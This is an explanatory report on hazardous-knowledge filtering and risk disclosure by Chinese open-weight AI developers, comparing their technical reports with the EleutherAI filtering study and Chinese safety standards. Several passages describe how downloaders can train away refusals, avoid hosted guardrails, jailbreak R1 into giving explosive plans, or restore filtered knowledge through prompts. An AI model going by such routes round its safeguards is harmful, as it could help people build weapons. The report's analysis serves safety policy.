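# Hazardous-data filtering and risk disclosure by Chinese open-weight AI developers

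## Open-weight models, dangerous knowledge and the Chinese developers

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Since early 2025, Chinese companies have published many of the most capable ones, and programmers around the world build on them. Some of what these models learn could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Chinese developers publish little about whether they keep such material out of their training data, and they seldom publish tests of dangerous abilities, so outsiders have to infer much of this from the finished models.

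### How a model learns, and what it means to publish one

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict the next word in a text. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs trillions of words of web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code through the model. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the one that actually follows. A model learns a good deal of chemistry by becoming good at predicting chemistry papers, without anyone entering facts by hand. This knowledge is spread across the weights in a form that no one can simply look up and delete.

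At this point the model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers teach it to do so by training it on sample conversations and then applying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the score for each attempt guides further changes to its weights. This later training includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

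As a rough rule, pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training shapes its behavior, but this rule is becoming less accurate. For its newest model, M4, the Chinese developer MiniMax used the equivalent of 20% of its pretraining compute on reinforcement learning, and trained specialist versions in 28 fields before merging them. Later training on that scale builds skills as well as shaping behavior, and skill at carrying out long tasks also matters for misuse. Most of a model's factual knowledge still comes from pretraining.

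A company publishes the weights by uploading the finished numbers and a licence to a site such as Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, for example, carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and works with common tools for running models locally, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). It has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them at a time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the largest releases, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in working memory. People without the hardware can rent it or use one of the many companies that host open models. The developer cannot recall copies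 once they have spread.

Open-weight releases include less than fully open-source ones. *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (Lv, 2026) explains that fully open-source models usually come with their training data, complete source code and an account of the training process. Developers of open-weight models do not usually release the data or the code, as Hall noted in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* in September 2026. Without the training data, people who download a model cannot check what hazardous material the developer removed from it.

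### Where a developer can act against misuse

A developer can intervene in the training data, in the model's trained behaviour, or on the servers that run the model for customers.

Hazardous-knowledge filtering, the earliest safeguard, removes from the training data technical text that would help someone make weapons, so that the model never learns it. The boundary is hard to draw because some of the same microbiology is useful to both weapon makers and vaccine researchers, and a crude filter makes the model worse at legitimate work. The developer also has to decide on the filtering before the most expensive stage of training begins, since changing it afterwards means repeating much of that stage.

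Refusal training comes later and costs far less. The developer collects requests the model should decline, trains it on suitable replies, and can repeat this whenever testers find a gap. A hosted guardrail is a separate filter on the company's servers, often a smaller model, that checks the user's request or the draft answer and blocks it if it looks dangerous. A company that hosts its model can also keep logs, close accounts and tighten the filter the day after someone finds a way around it.

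These measures fare differently when someone downloads the weights:

| Measure | Where it sits | Does it travel with the download? | What a downloader can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous-knowledge filtering | In what the weights never learned | Yes | Supply the missing knowledge from elsewhere |
| Refusal training | In the weights | Yes | Change the weights so that the model no longer refuses |
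| Hosted guardrail | On the company's servers | No | Nothing is needed |

At least one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, has written this distinction into its rules. Under the risk-management framework it published in December 2026, it assesses its downloadable models separately from its website and API. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek must test candidates for open release without the service-level safeguards, because downstream users could run the models that way.

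Data filtering matters more for an open-weight model than for one behind a company's interface. A company that hosts its model can leave dangerous knowledge in the weights and still restrict access to it by training the model to refuse, adding a guardrail around the model and cutting off users. A company that publishes the weights loses the guardrail and the ability to cut off users, and users can strip out the refusals. Filtering is the one protection that a downloader cannot simply switch off, because the model never learned the filtered material. A determined user can still train that material back in or paste the relevant documents into a prompt, but experiments on smaller models suggest that filtering raises the effort required.

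### The developers and their releases

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reports that after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama, the American company Meta's open-weight model. Five Chinese developers are most relevant to this topic.

DeepSeek is a start-up in Hangzhou. Its R1 model, built to reason step by step before answering, triggered a fall in the chip maker Nvidia's shares that was the largest single-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, develops the Qwen models in many sizes, some small enough to run on a personal computer and others large enough to need a data centre.

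Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. It deliberately limited the ability of its October 2026 upgrade to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). People who download the model get such a limit only if the company trained it into the model rather than only applying it on its servers.

Z.ai is the international name of Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models. In *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model*, Shen (2026) described the company's GLM-5.2 as the first Chinese release to reach the global top three on a major benchmark. MiniMax makes speech and image models alongside its M series of language models.

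Their main releases since R1, up to early December 2026, are these:

- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, by the running log that DeepSeek (2025) keeps for programmers. V3.2 followed on 1 December 2025 and a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026.
- June 2026: Z.ai opened GLM-5.2, as Chang reported in *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* (2026).
- 17 July 2026: Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which it presented as the largest open-weight system in the world, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026).
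- 13 August 2026: DeepSeek issued the official version of V4 Pro. On the same day Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, the first time, Lv noted, that it had done so for a model in its top "Max" tier.
- Late August 2026: Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026).
- 17 October 2026: DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash-1017, which Brand and Lambert included in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (2026), their regular survey of open models.
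- 23 October 2026: MiniMax published the weights of M3.1 Flash, with 428 billion parameters, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026).
- Early November 2026: Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it had already offered through its own applications.
- 16 November 2026: Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max and kept the weights closed, as Stan reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026).
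- 23 November 2026: Z.ai opened GLM-5.4 to all subscribers of its coding service. It promised access through its programming interface after a safety assessment and said that it planned to release the weights responsibly, according to Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026).
- 3 December 2026: MiniMax launched M4, with the weights to follow some weeks later, according to ifanr's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026).
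- Early December 2026: Alibaba published the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, a much smaller relative of Qwen4-Max.

The last few entries depart from the usual practice of publishing a flagship's weights. Alibaba released the weights of its top tier in August but kept the next generation closed three months later. Z.ai and MiniMax launched flagships as services and deferred releasing the weights. Such a delay gives a developer time to test a model and see how customers use it before making an irreversible release.

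Chinese models are widely used. Hugging Face (2026) reported in its spring review that they accounted for 41% of downloads from its platform over the preceding year, more than any other country's models. For the year to August 2025, The Decoder reported a much narrower Chinese lead over American developers, 17.1% to 15.8%. The two Chinese shares don't show a simple rise, because a national share depends heavily on whether the total includes models from individuals and scattered groups with no clear home country. Hugging Face attributes about half of all downloads on the platform to such models.

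Alibaba's Qwen is the largest single model family. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper for a US congressional commission, reports that other people had made over 100,000 derivatives of it by March 2026. A derivative is a modified version of someone else's model, and it normally keeps most of what the original learned in pretraining, so Alibaba's choices about what to filter also affect many models with other names.

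Downloads are a loose proxy for use, since one copy may serve thousands of people or none. Another measure is traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which programmers send requests to many different models, though this excludes everyone who runs a model privately. Seven of OpenRouter's ten most-used models in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cited. These models appeal to users partly because of their price and partly because they are not subject to an American company's restrictions. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the platform's investigators turned to a Chinese open-weight model because commercial American ones had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

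### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Debate about these models often conflates four matters that require different evidence: what the developer filtered, what it disclosed, what knowledge the model contains, and which dangerous requests it will answer. Only the developer knows directly what it filtered. Anyone can check what it disclosed by reading the technical reports and the model cards, which are short descriptions released with the models. Testers can assess a model's knowledge by examining it, preferably without refusals interfering, and its willingness to answer by sending it dangerous requests and counting the refusals.

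In a hypothetical example, a developer removes documents about nerve agents from the pretraining data for its model, Heron, but keeps the literature on pathogens. The developer's technical report describes the removal of spam and duplicate pages but does not mention weapons. Heron scores about as well as a specialist in tests of practical laboratory biology. On the developer's website, it refuses nearly every request for help with a dangerous pathogen.

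Heron's developer filtered out material on nerve agents, but someone who read only the report would assume that it had removed no weapons material. Weak answers about nerve agents would not be enough to establish that this filtering had taken place, since refusal training or a shortage of good public text could also explain them. The cause of the refusals on the website is also unclear. If a hosted guardrail produces most of them, a downloaded copy of Heron will answer much more freely with the same weights, although someone who had tried only the website might think the model was unable to answer biology questions.

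## What the developers say they removed from their training data

Developers routinely discard much of the text they collect before pretraining, because web data includes advertising, machine-written filler and near-identical pages that teach a model little. Practically any developer of a large model can therefore say that it filtered its training data. This claim is relevant to weapons only if the developer also says what it filtered for.

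### Three kinds of filtering

A filter is a rule that a developer applies to each document or passage to decide whether the model will train on it. Quality filtering removes spam, duplicates and poor text to make the model more capable. Content-compliance filtering removes text barred by law or company rules, such as obscene or politically forbidden material. Hazardous-knowledge filtering removes technical text that is useful for making weapons.

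These definitions depend on the developer's reason for removing a document. The technique is no guide, because a keyword list or a classifier (a small model that sorts documents into categories) can serve any of the three purposes. A few awkward documents show how far apart the purposes lie:

| Document | Quality filter | Content-compliance filter | Hazardous-knowledge filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university virology textbook | Keeps it, and may favour it | Keeps it | Depends on the passage |
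| A news story about a nerve-agent attack | Keeps it | Depends on the rules about terrorism and politics | Keeps it |
| An obscene page with no technical content | Often removes it | Removes it | Keeps it |
| A garbled copy of weapon-making instructions | Removes it | Removes it if a rule bars such instructions | Removes it |

The textbook is the hardest of these to filter. Most of it explains how viruses infect cells and how the body fights them, which any medical student needs to know. A few pages may describe how to grow a dangerous virus, or why one strain spreads more easily than another. A developer that filters whole documents must either remove the book or keep those pages. Filtering by passage could remove only the hazardous parts, but the developer would have less context for judging each passage. Filtering for quality favors keeping the textbook, because developers want more clear,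 dense writing.

A crude keyword filter could wrongly remove the news story because it names the poison, lists the victims' symptoms and quotes weapons inspectors. Nobody could make the poison using the story, so removing it would deprive the model of information about a public event without making anyone safer. Reports about removing material like the obscene page can mislead, because a developer could remove a billion such pages, truthfully announce that it had taken harmful content out of its data, and still have every chemistry paper in it.

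Filters can also have unintended effects. A quality filter may drop hazardous instructions because they are badly spelled but keep a well-edited journal article that contains the same steps.

Content-compliance filtering and hazardous-knowledge filtering overlap where a law or company policy forbids weapon-making instructions. But much of the relevant biology appears in scientific papers that are legal to publish, so a developer could follow every rule on removing forbidden text, including China's, and still train its model on those papers.

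### What a full description looks like

*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by EleutherAI, gives an unusually complete account of hazardous-knowledge filtering. EleutherAI, a research group that builds and publishes open models, worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford to try to stop a model from learning the biology covered by the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). WMDP's biology section has about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that someone would need before trying to build a biological weapon. This knowledge is not dangerous in itself, so the researchers could be fairly open about how they removed it.

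The researchers filtered the data in two stages. A simple program first searched each document for about 6,000 terms that rarely appear outside the literature of concern. About 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed. The researchers then used a classifier to choose which of the rest to remove. They had trained it on about 20,000 papers labelled as containing risky knowledge and about 60,000 on general biology, all supplied with WMDP, along with some artificial examples. The pipeline processed more than 400 million documents and added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

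To measure the effect of filtering, the group trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on up to 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments) each. The models differed only in their data, so the group could attribute any difference in results to the filtering. The best filtered models did little better than guessing on the WMDP biology questions, but about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and language.

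The researchers also tried a simpler filter that skipped the classifier and rejected every document containing two or more of the listed terms, which removed about 10% of the training data. Using it throughout training lowered the WMDP score slightly further, but also slightly lowered the score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Their preferred setup used the simpler filter for the first 500 billion tokens and both stages for the final 50 billion. They concluded that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much.

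However, when the group included the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt, a filtered model answered questions about that paper nearly as well as the unfiltered model did.

The models were also small. Recent Chinese flagship models have many times more parameters and train on roughly 50 to 65 times as much text, and EleutherAI left how its results change with scale to future work. Expense is unlikely to be the main obstacle to filtering at that scale. Filtering costs grow with the amount of text, while training costs also grow with the size of the model, so filtering should take up a smaller share of a larger project's budget.

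EleutherAI reported what it removed from its training data, how much it removed, what method it used, and what effect it measured. Readers can check any developer's report for the same information.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's published accounts of its data are short. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a corpus of 14.8 trillion tokens, with a higher share of mathematics and programming than its predecessor and more languages besides English and Chinese. About filtering, the company writes only that it refined its processing "to minimize redundancy while maintaining corpus diversity". This is quality filtering, and DeepSeek does not say how much text it removed or how. The description of the data does not mention removing text because it was illegal, offensive or dangerous.

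DeepSeek made R1 by further training the pretrained V3 model, so R1 could draw on whatever V3 learned in pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) states that V3's pretraining data consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, and that DeepSeek did not deliberately add machine-written text, although some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

The same report gives the most exact account of a removal among the Chinese reports discussed here. DeepSeek searched its pretraining data for text that shared a run of ten words with the questions or model answers of the tests it planned to use, and deleted the matches. In mathematics alone it removed about six million texts. Developers call this decontamination. It does not fit any of the three kinds of filtering, because its purpose is to stop a model from scoring well by memorising the tests. DeepSeek acknowledges that the method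 misses paraphrased questions.

Decontamination still shows that by early 2025 DeepSeek could search a huge body of text for listed strings and count what it deleted. The first stage of EleutherAI's filter uses the same basic operation. To search for weapons-relevant terms, DeepSeek would have needed a different list and, to avoid losing too many harmless papers, a second stage to check the matches.

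The safety appendix of *DeepSeek-R1* also uses the word "filtering", but for a guardrail on DeepSeek's hosted service rather than for the removal of training data. The guardrail compares each user's question with a list of sensitive keywords. If a question matches, the system sends the exchange to V3 with a set of written safety standards, and can retract the answer. One standard forbids advice on making dangerous items and lists weapons, ammunition, drugs and "controlled biochemicals", so DeepSeek had identified dangerous chemistry and biology as something to block in conversations. It advises other companies that host R1 to build a similar system.

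DeepSeek also warned that jailbreaks could lead R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and that further training by users could undermine the model's built-in protections, which are added after pretraining. DeepSeek's description of the pretraining data does not mention removing any of the underlying knowledge.

For V4, DeepSeek more than doubled the corpus, to over 32 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company filtered web data to remove text that software had generated in bulk or from templates. The stated aim was to avoid model collapse, the gradual loss of quality that can occur when models learn from the output of other models. This too is quality filtering, and DeepSeek again does not report how much text it removed, how the filter worked or what effect the filtering had on its own.

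The company tested the pretrained V4-Pro on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. V4-Pro scored 55.2, compared with 28.3 for V3.2. The gain reflects a larger model as well as different data, so it does not isolate the effect of any filter.

For V4, DeepSeek gave priority to long documents, especially scientific papers and technical reports. EleutherAI's filter searched this same literature for risky biology, so a developer that seeks out more of it has more to screen, even though the great majority of such papers have nothing to do with weapons.

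DeepSeek writes that V4's data build on V3's and that it "largely" followed the same preparation steps. V3's report similarly describes refinements to an earlier pipeline. DeepSeek could therefore still be using a filter it built years ago without mentioning it in the latest report, and the word "largely" leaves unclear which steps changed.

### Qwen3 and GLM-5

Alibaba comes closest to describing a safety filter. Its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that labelled more than 30 trillion tokens of training text for "educational value, fields, domains, and safety", among other properties. The Qwen team used the labels to support "more effective data filtering and combination". It then trained small models on different mixtures of the labelled text to find out which worked best.

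The Qwen3 team does not define "safety". It might have counted a document as unsafe for being pornographic, breaking a political rule, or explaining how to culture a pathogen. The team also does not explain what it did with unsafe documents. It may have deleted them, used them less often, or kept them because the small models did better with them. The token totals do not show how much text was removed, because Alibaba does not state how much it had before filtering or whether all 30 trillion labelled tokens went into the final corpus of about 36 trillion.

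The passage shows that Alibaba had a suitable tool. A system that labels each document by field and by safety could identify, for example, virology papers marked as dangerous, and identifying such documents is the main part of filtering hazardous knowledge. Alibaba does not say in the passage whether it used the system this way.

Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, part of an index in which researchers grade AI companies on what they disclose, examined the same passage. The graders gave Alibaba no credit on the questions about its data-processing methods, their purposes and how the company carried them out. They found that Alibaba had described some processing but had not specified the methods or explained how it processed text for pretraining. The graders' examples of acceptable purposes include removing toxic, personal and low-quality data, but not weapons-relevant knowledge.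 A company that did no hazardous-knowledge filtering could therefore earn full marks on these questions without mentioning the subject.

Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on text that one model extracted from a large collection of PDF-like documents, and on trillions of tokens that other models wrote, including textbooks and questions with answers. A filter that covered only web pages would miss both sources. Scanned documents can contain specialist literature that never appeared as a web page, and a model that writes textbooks can pass on what it learned from its own training data. A full account of filtering would therefore have to state which sources the filter covered.

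In *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai reports training on 28.5 trillion tokens and describes a more elaborate selection process. It added a classifier to find high-quality web pages that its standard classifiers had missed. It also trained a "World Knowledge" classifier, using Wikipedia entries and examples labelled by a language model, to recover useful facts from web pages of medium or low quality. For code, it removed near-duplicates and sampled files by quality.

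All of this is quality filtering. Z.ai wanted its model to know obscure facts that appear on only a few pages, so it built the World Knowledge classifier to keep such pages when an ordinary quality filter would discard them. Like the classifier in EleutherAI's second stage, it is a small model trained on labelled examples to recognise a kind of knowledge, but EleutherAI used its classifier to remove the text it recognised. Nothing in Z.ai's description suggests that it wanted dangerous facts in particular, but the description includes no step to exclude them from the pages the classifier kept.

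### The five models compared

The table shows what the developers report about how they prepared their pretraining data. The R1 entry covers only what its report adds to the account of V3.

| Report | What the developer removed | How much | Method | Measured effect | Kind of filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | Redundant text | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Quality |
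| *DeepSeek-R1* | Text that matched test questions or answers | About 6 million texts in mathematics; no figure for other fields | Search for shared runs of ten words | Not stated | None of the three (decontamination) |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Web text generated in bulk or from templates | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated for the filter alone | Quality |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | Not stated | Not stated | Labels for safety and other properties, with no rule for removal | Not stated for the safety label | Unclear |
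| *GLM-5* | Lower-quality web text and near-duplicate code | Not stated | Classifiers for quality and world knowledge | Not stated | Quality |

DeepSeek and Alibaba do not mention removing CBRN material when they describe their pretraining data, and Z.ai does not mention it when describing its web pages and code. Only Qwen3's safety label could refer to such a step. This finding covers only what the companies wrote, and it does not extend to Moonshot, MiniMax, or later Qwen and GLM models, where practices may differ.

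Open-weight developers everywhere often describe their training data only briefly. In *What Carries Forward?*, Ul Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the official documents for 41 releases or groups of releases, from 17 model families, against a fixed list of questions about pretraining. For 27 of these, the developers had published the model weights and little else. Of this group, 23 earned credit for stating the size of the training data, but only 14 for explaining the purpose of the data processing, 10 for the methods and 6 for how they were carried out. The 14 more open projects, which also shared training code and data resources, all met the three processing criteria.

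None of the 27 open-weight entries earned credit for breaking down training data by subject. Without a breakdown, an outsider cannot tell whether virology makes up a thousandth of a model's training text or is absent. Ul Islam and Zaman stress that a score of zero means too little disclosure under their criteria, not that the developer skipped the practice. They also found that developers do not reliably carry details over from one report to the next. DeepSeek's total score fell from 6 to 3 out of 24 over successive releases.

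### How Western developers describe their filtering

Some Western developers say they filtered for weapons material. OpenAI says it removed CBRN material from the training data of gpt-oss, its open-weight model. None of the five Chinese reports names its target this way. EleutherAI cited gpt-oss as an example of a model whose developer reports filtering for safety, but noted that no such developer had described its method, the amount it removed or a precise measure of the effect. It attributed companies' reluctance to discuss pretraining to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits, pressures that do not depend on where a company is based.

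Other Western developers describe removing different material. In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google says it filtered out certain personal information and other sensitive data to protect privacy, which is content-compliance filtering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another Western open-weight model, describes filtering for harmful content and lists the steps as removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data. Beam's developers leave filtering tailored to individual harms to future models.

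## What Chinese rules require developers to filter and test

Chinese rules require companies that offer AI services to the public to filter their training data and test their models, and official documents set numerical thresholds for both. These documents define harmful text mainly by its political, social and legal character, and the categories they list do not include technical knowledge useful for building weapons.

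### The binding rules

The main regulation is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. It applies to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 4 forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene or false. Article 7 requires providers to use training data from lawful sources and take steps to make it more truthful, accurate and diverse. Providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, regulators can suspend the service.

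The regulation contains no thresholds. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, supplied them in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually called TC260-003. A company assesses itself against this document, or hires an outside assessor, and submits the report when it files. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that builds on TC260-003, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its English translation appears as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The "T" in "GB/T" marks a recommended standard rather than a mandatory one, so the standard's practical force comes from its use in the filing process.

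Alibaba's cloud division and MiniMax helped write both texts, Zhipu helped with TC260-003, and DeepSeek helped with the national standard.

### From data source to finished model

Both documents set out much the same procedure. Under the 2025 standard, a provider works through these steps:

1. Before collecting from a source, the provider checks a random sample of its content. A source can be a website, a data supplier or a public dataset. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy information", the provider may not collect from that source.
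2. After collecting, the provider samples the material again. If the share is now above 5%, it may not train on anything from that source.
3. The provider filters all the remaining data, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and human spot checks.
4. People then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must be clean.
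5. The provider tests the answers of the trained model.

"Illegal and unhealthy information" means mainly the first 29 of 31 risks listed in an appendix. The keyword list should contain at least 10,000 terms, and the provider should update it weekly. The appendix sorts the risks into five groups, with minimum numbers of keywords and test questions for each risk:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
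|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, promotion of terrorism, pornography | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex or age | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | No minimum | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | No minimum | 20 |
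| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | Gross scientific errors in medical services | No minimum | 20 |

The provider must test the model with three sets of questions. The largest has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. The provider must ask the model at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of every listed risk. The test applies to the model's original output, before any further processing, so a provider cannot reach 90% by running the answers through a hosted guardrail. Any good behaviour the test measures should therefore be present in the released weights, at least until someone modifies them.

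A second set contains at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with 20 or more for each of the 17 political, social and discrimination risks. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300. The third set contains at least 500 acceptable questions about subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of these, so a company cannot pass by training its model to avoid politics altogether.

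The 2025 standard has the 5% rule for sources and the 90% rule for answers in its main text, and the other thresholds in an appendix of reference methods. TC260-003 made the pass rates and sample sizes compulsory, but only recommended the sizes of the keyword list and question sets. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published English translations of both documents, considers it unclear how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete.

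### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to train on an online forum with 200,000 pages. It draws 1,000 pages at random, and its reviewers find listed content on 62 of them, or 6.2%. The developer must therefore leave out the whole forum, including the large majority of pages that have no listed content.

In a second forum of the same size, reviewers find 38 bad pages in a sample of 1,000, or 3.8%, so the developer may collect it. A fresh sample after collection contains 41 bad pages, or 4.1%, which is also within the limit. The developer must then filter the forum page by page. If 4% of its 200,000 pages are bad, that is about 8,000 pages. If the filter removes 7,500 of them and nothing else, 500 remain among 192,500 pages, or about 0.26%. These pages join the rest of the training text for the final check, which allows up to 160 bad items in a sample of 4,000 read by humans.

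The standard does not fix the sample size for judging a source, and the size affects whether the source passes. If 7% of a source's pages are bad, a random sample of 100 will contain five or fewer bad pages, and the source will pass, about 29% of the time. With a sample of 1,000, it will pass less than 1% of the time.

### What happens to a lawful paper on pathogens

Now suppose the source is a virology journal, and one of its papers explains which mutations help a bird-flu virus spread between mammals. A reviewer checks the paper against the 29 risks and marks it as clean, because it does not incite anyone, promote terrorism, insult an ethnic group or reveal private information. The journal passes with a share of bad content close to zero. The paper also contains nothing that the filter in the third step is meant to remove. The duty to make training data accurate and diverse is, if anything,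 a reason to keep it.

Copyright is the most likely reason for a developer to exclude a biology paper from its training data. Intellectual property infringement is one of the listed risks, so a cautious developer might leave out journals it has no permission to use. That would remove some hazardous biology by accident, but equally hazardous papers under an open licence would stay.

Some weapons material falls within the categories. A poison-making manual from an extremist group would probably count as promoting terrorism, and the list includes a catch-all for other content that the law prohibits. A company can also interpret the categories broadly. DeepSeek's guardrail for R1, for example, covered advice on "controlled biochemicals". But no category mentions chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers technical knowledge because it could be misused.

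The rules for refusals have the same gap. A developer could fill its set of forbidden questions without including one about weapons. The standard requires providers to make their models refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously seek illegal and unhealthy information, and answer all others. Read literally, it requires models to answer a calmly worded technical question about growing a virus.

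TC260-003 mentioned weapons once, in a general provision that providers should pay attention to the risk of people using generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It included no category, threshold or test questions for this risk. The provision was in chapter four, but the compulsory assessment covered only chapters five to eight. The 2025 standard drops the sentence and does not mention such weapons.

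A companion standard is devoted to training data. CSET translated a draft of it, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. China finalised the standard in April 2025, but CSET had not found a public copy of the full final text when it published the translation, so the final version may contain a provision on weapons.

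### The advice to exclude weapons data

In non-binding documents, Chinese officials and experts have recommended filtering hazardous knowledge out of training data. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) advises developers to select training data strictly and exclude "sensitive data" on high-risk subjects, including missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The reason, given in its list of risks, is that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, acquire and use such weapons.

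This is close to what EleutherAI did with its filtered models. But the framework's advice doesn't define "sensitive data" or give a threshold, so a developer would have to decide whether the bird-flu paper qualified.

Version 2.0 followed in September 2025 and kept the advice. According to China Daily (2025), it says developers often train models on broad datasets that may contain basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also warns about retrieval, in which a model looks up documents while answering. This addition is sensible because filtering the training data doesn't stop a model from using such documents, as EleutherAI's test with abstracts showed.

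Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, described version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. Version 2.0 warns that defects in a base model can spread to the many models built on it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer found its remedy unsatisfying because it only calls for stronger assessment of how such flaws spread.

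### Does any of this reach a company that only publishes weights?

As worded, the Interim Measures probably don't apply to developers that only release open weights. They cover services to the mainland public, including those offered through a programming interface, but exempt companies and research institutions that develop generative AI without offering it to that public. The drafting history supports this reading. PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) explains that an earlier draft applied to anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the public. The final text dropped "develops" and limited the rules to those who serve the public directly.

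The 2025 standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc." A file of weights on Hugging Face is neither kind of interface, although "etc." could allow regulators to include it. For models that run on a user's own device, the standard requires the provider to include a module that screens answers against a keyword list, keeps logs and receives updates, but someone who downloads only the weights doesn't get this module.

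In practice the gap is narrower, because the main developers also run their own services. Any model they offer to the mainland public has to meet the data rules, and the published weights come from the same training. TC260-003 added indirect pressure by requiring companies that build services on someone else's foundation model to choose one that its developer had filed with the authorities. The 2025 standard omits this clause. A developer that published weights without serving the mainland public could avoid all these duties.

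The rules require little public disclosure. A provider must tell the public who its service is for and what it is suitable for. It must also tell users about the service's limitations and use of personal information, and summarize the models and algorithms behind it. Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, providers must explain the sources and types of their training data to government inspectors on request, and the inspectors must keep commercial secrets confidential. The assessment report a company files under TC260-003 covers its data checks and test results, but the company does not have to publish it.

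DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai could therefore have given regulators a full account of their content-compliance filtering while describing only quality filtering in their technical reports. The lack of detail in those reports is not evidence that the companies broke the rules. Because the assessment does not cover weapons knowledge, a successful filing would not be evidence that they removed it.

### Why Beijing has allowed open releases

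The Chinese government has the power to stop companies from publishing weights. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) inferred that officials did not regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. His explanations are hypotheses, based partly on conversations with Chinese and foreign experts.

Open models put Chinese technology into products around the world, help start-ups attract investors and staff, and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. They also undercut American companies' prices while the United States is restricting China's access to chips.

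Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy. A dissident could run an open model privately, but would still have to reach other people through platforms that verify identities and monitor users. The strongest models also need expensive hardware, and their developers build some political discipline into the weights. He thinks a cyberattack could more plausibly change the policy. But he notes that an attacker also needs skill and computing power, and that Chinese systems were already vulnerable to well-equipped states.

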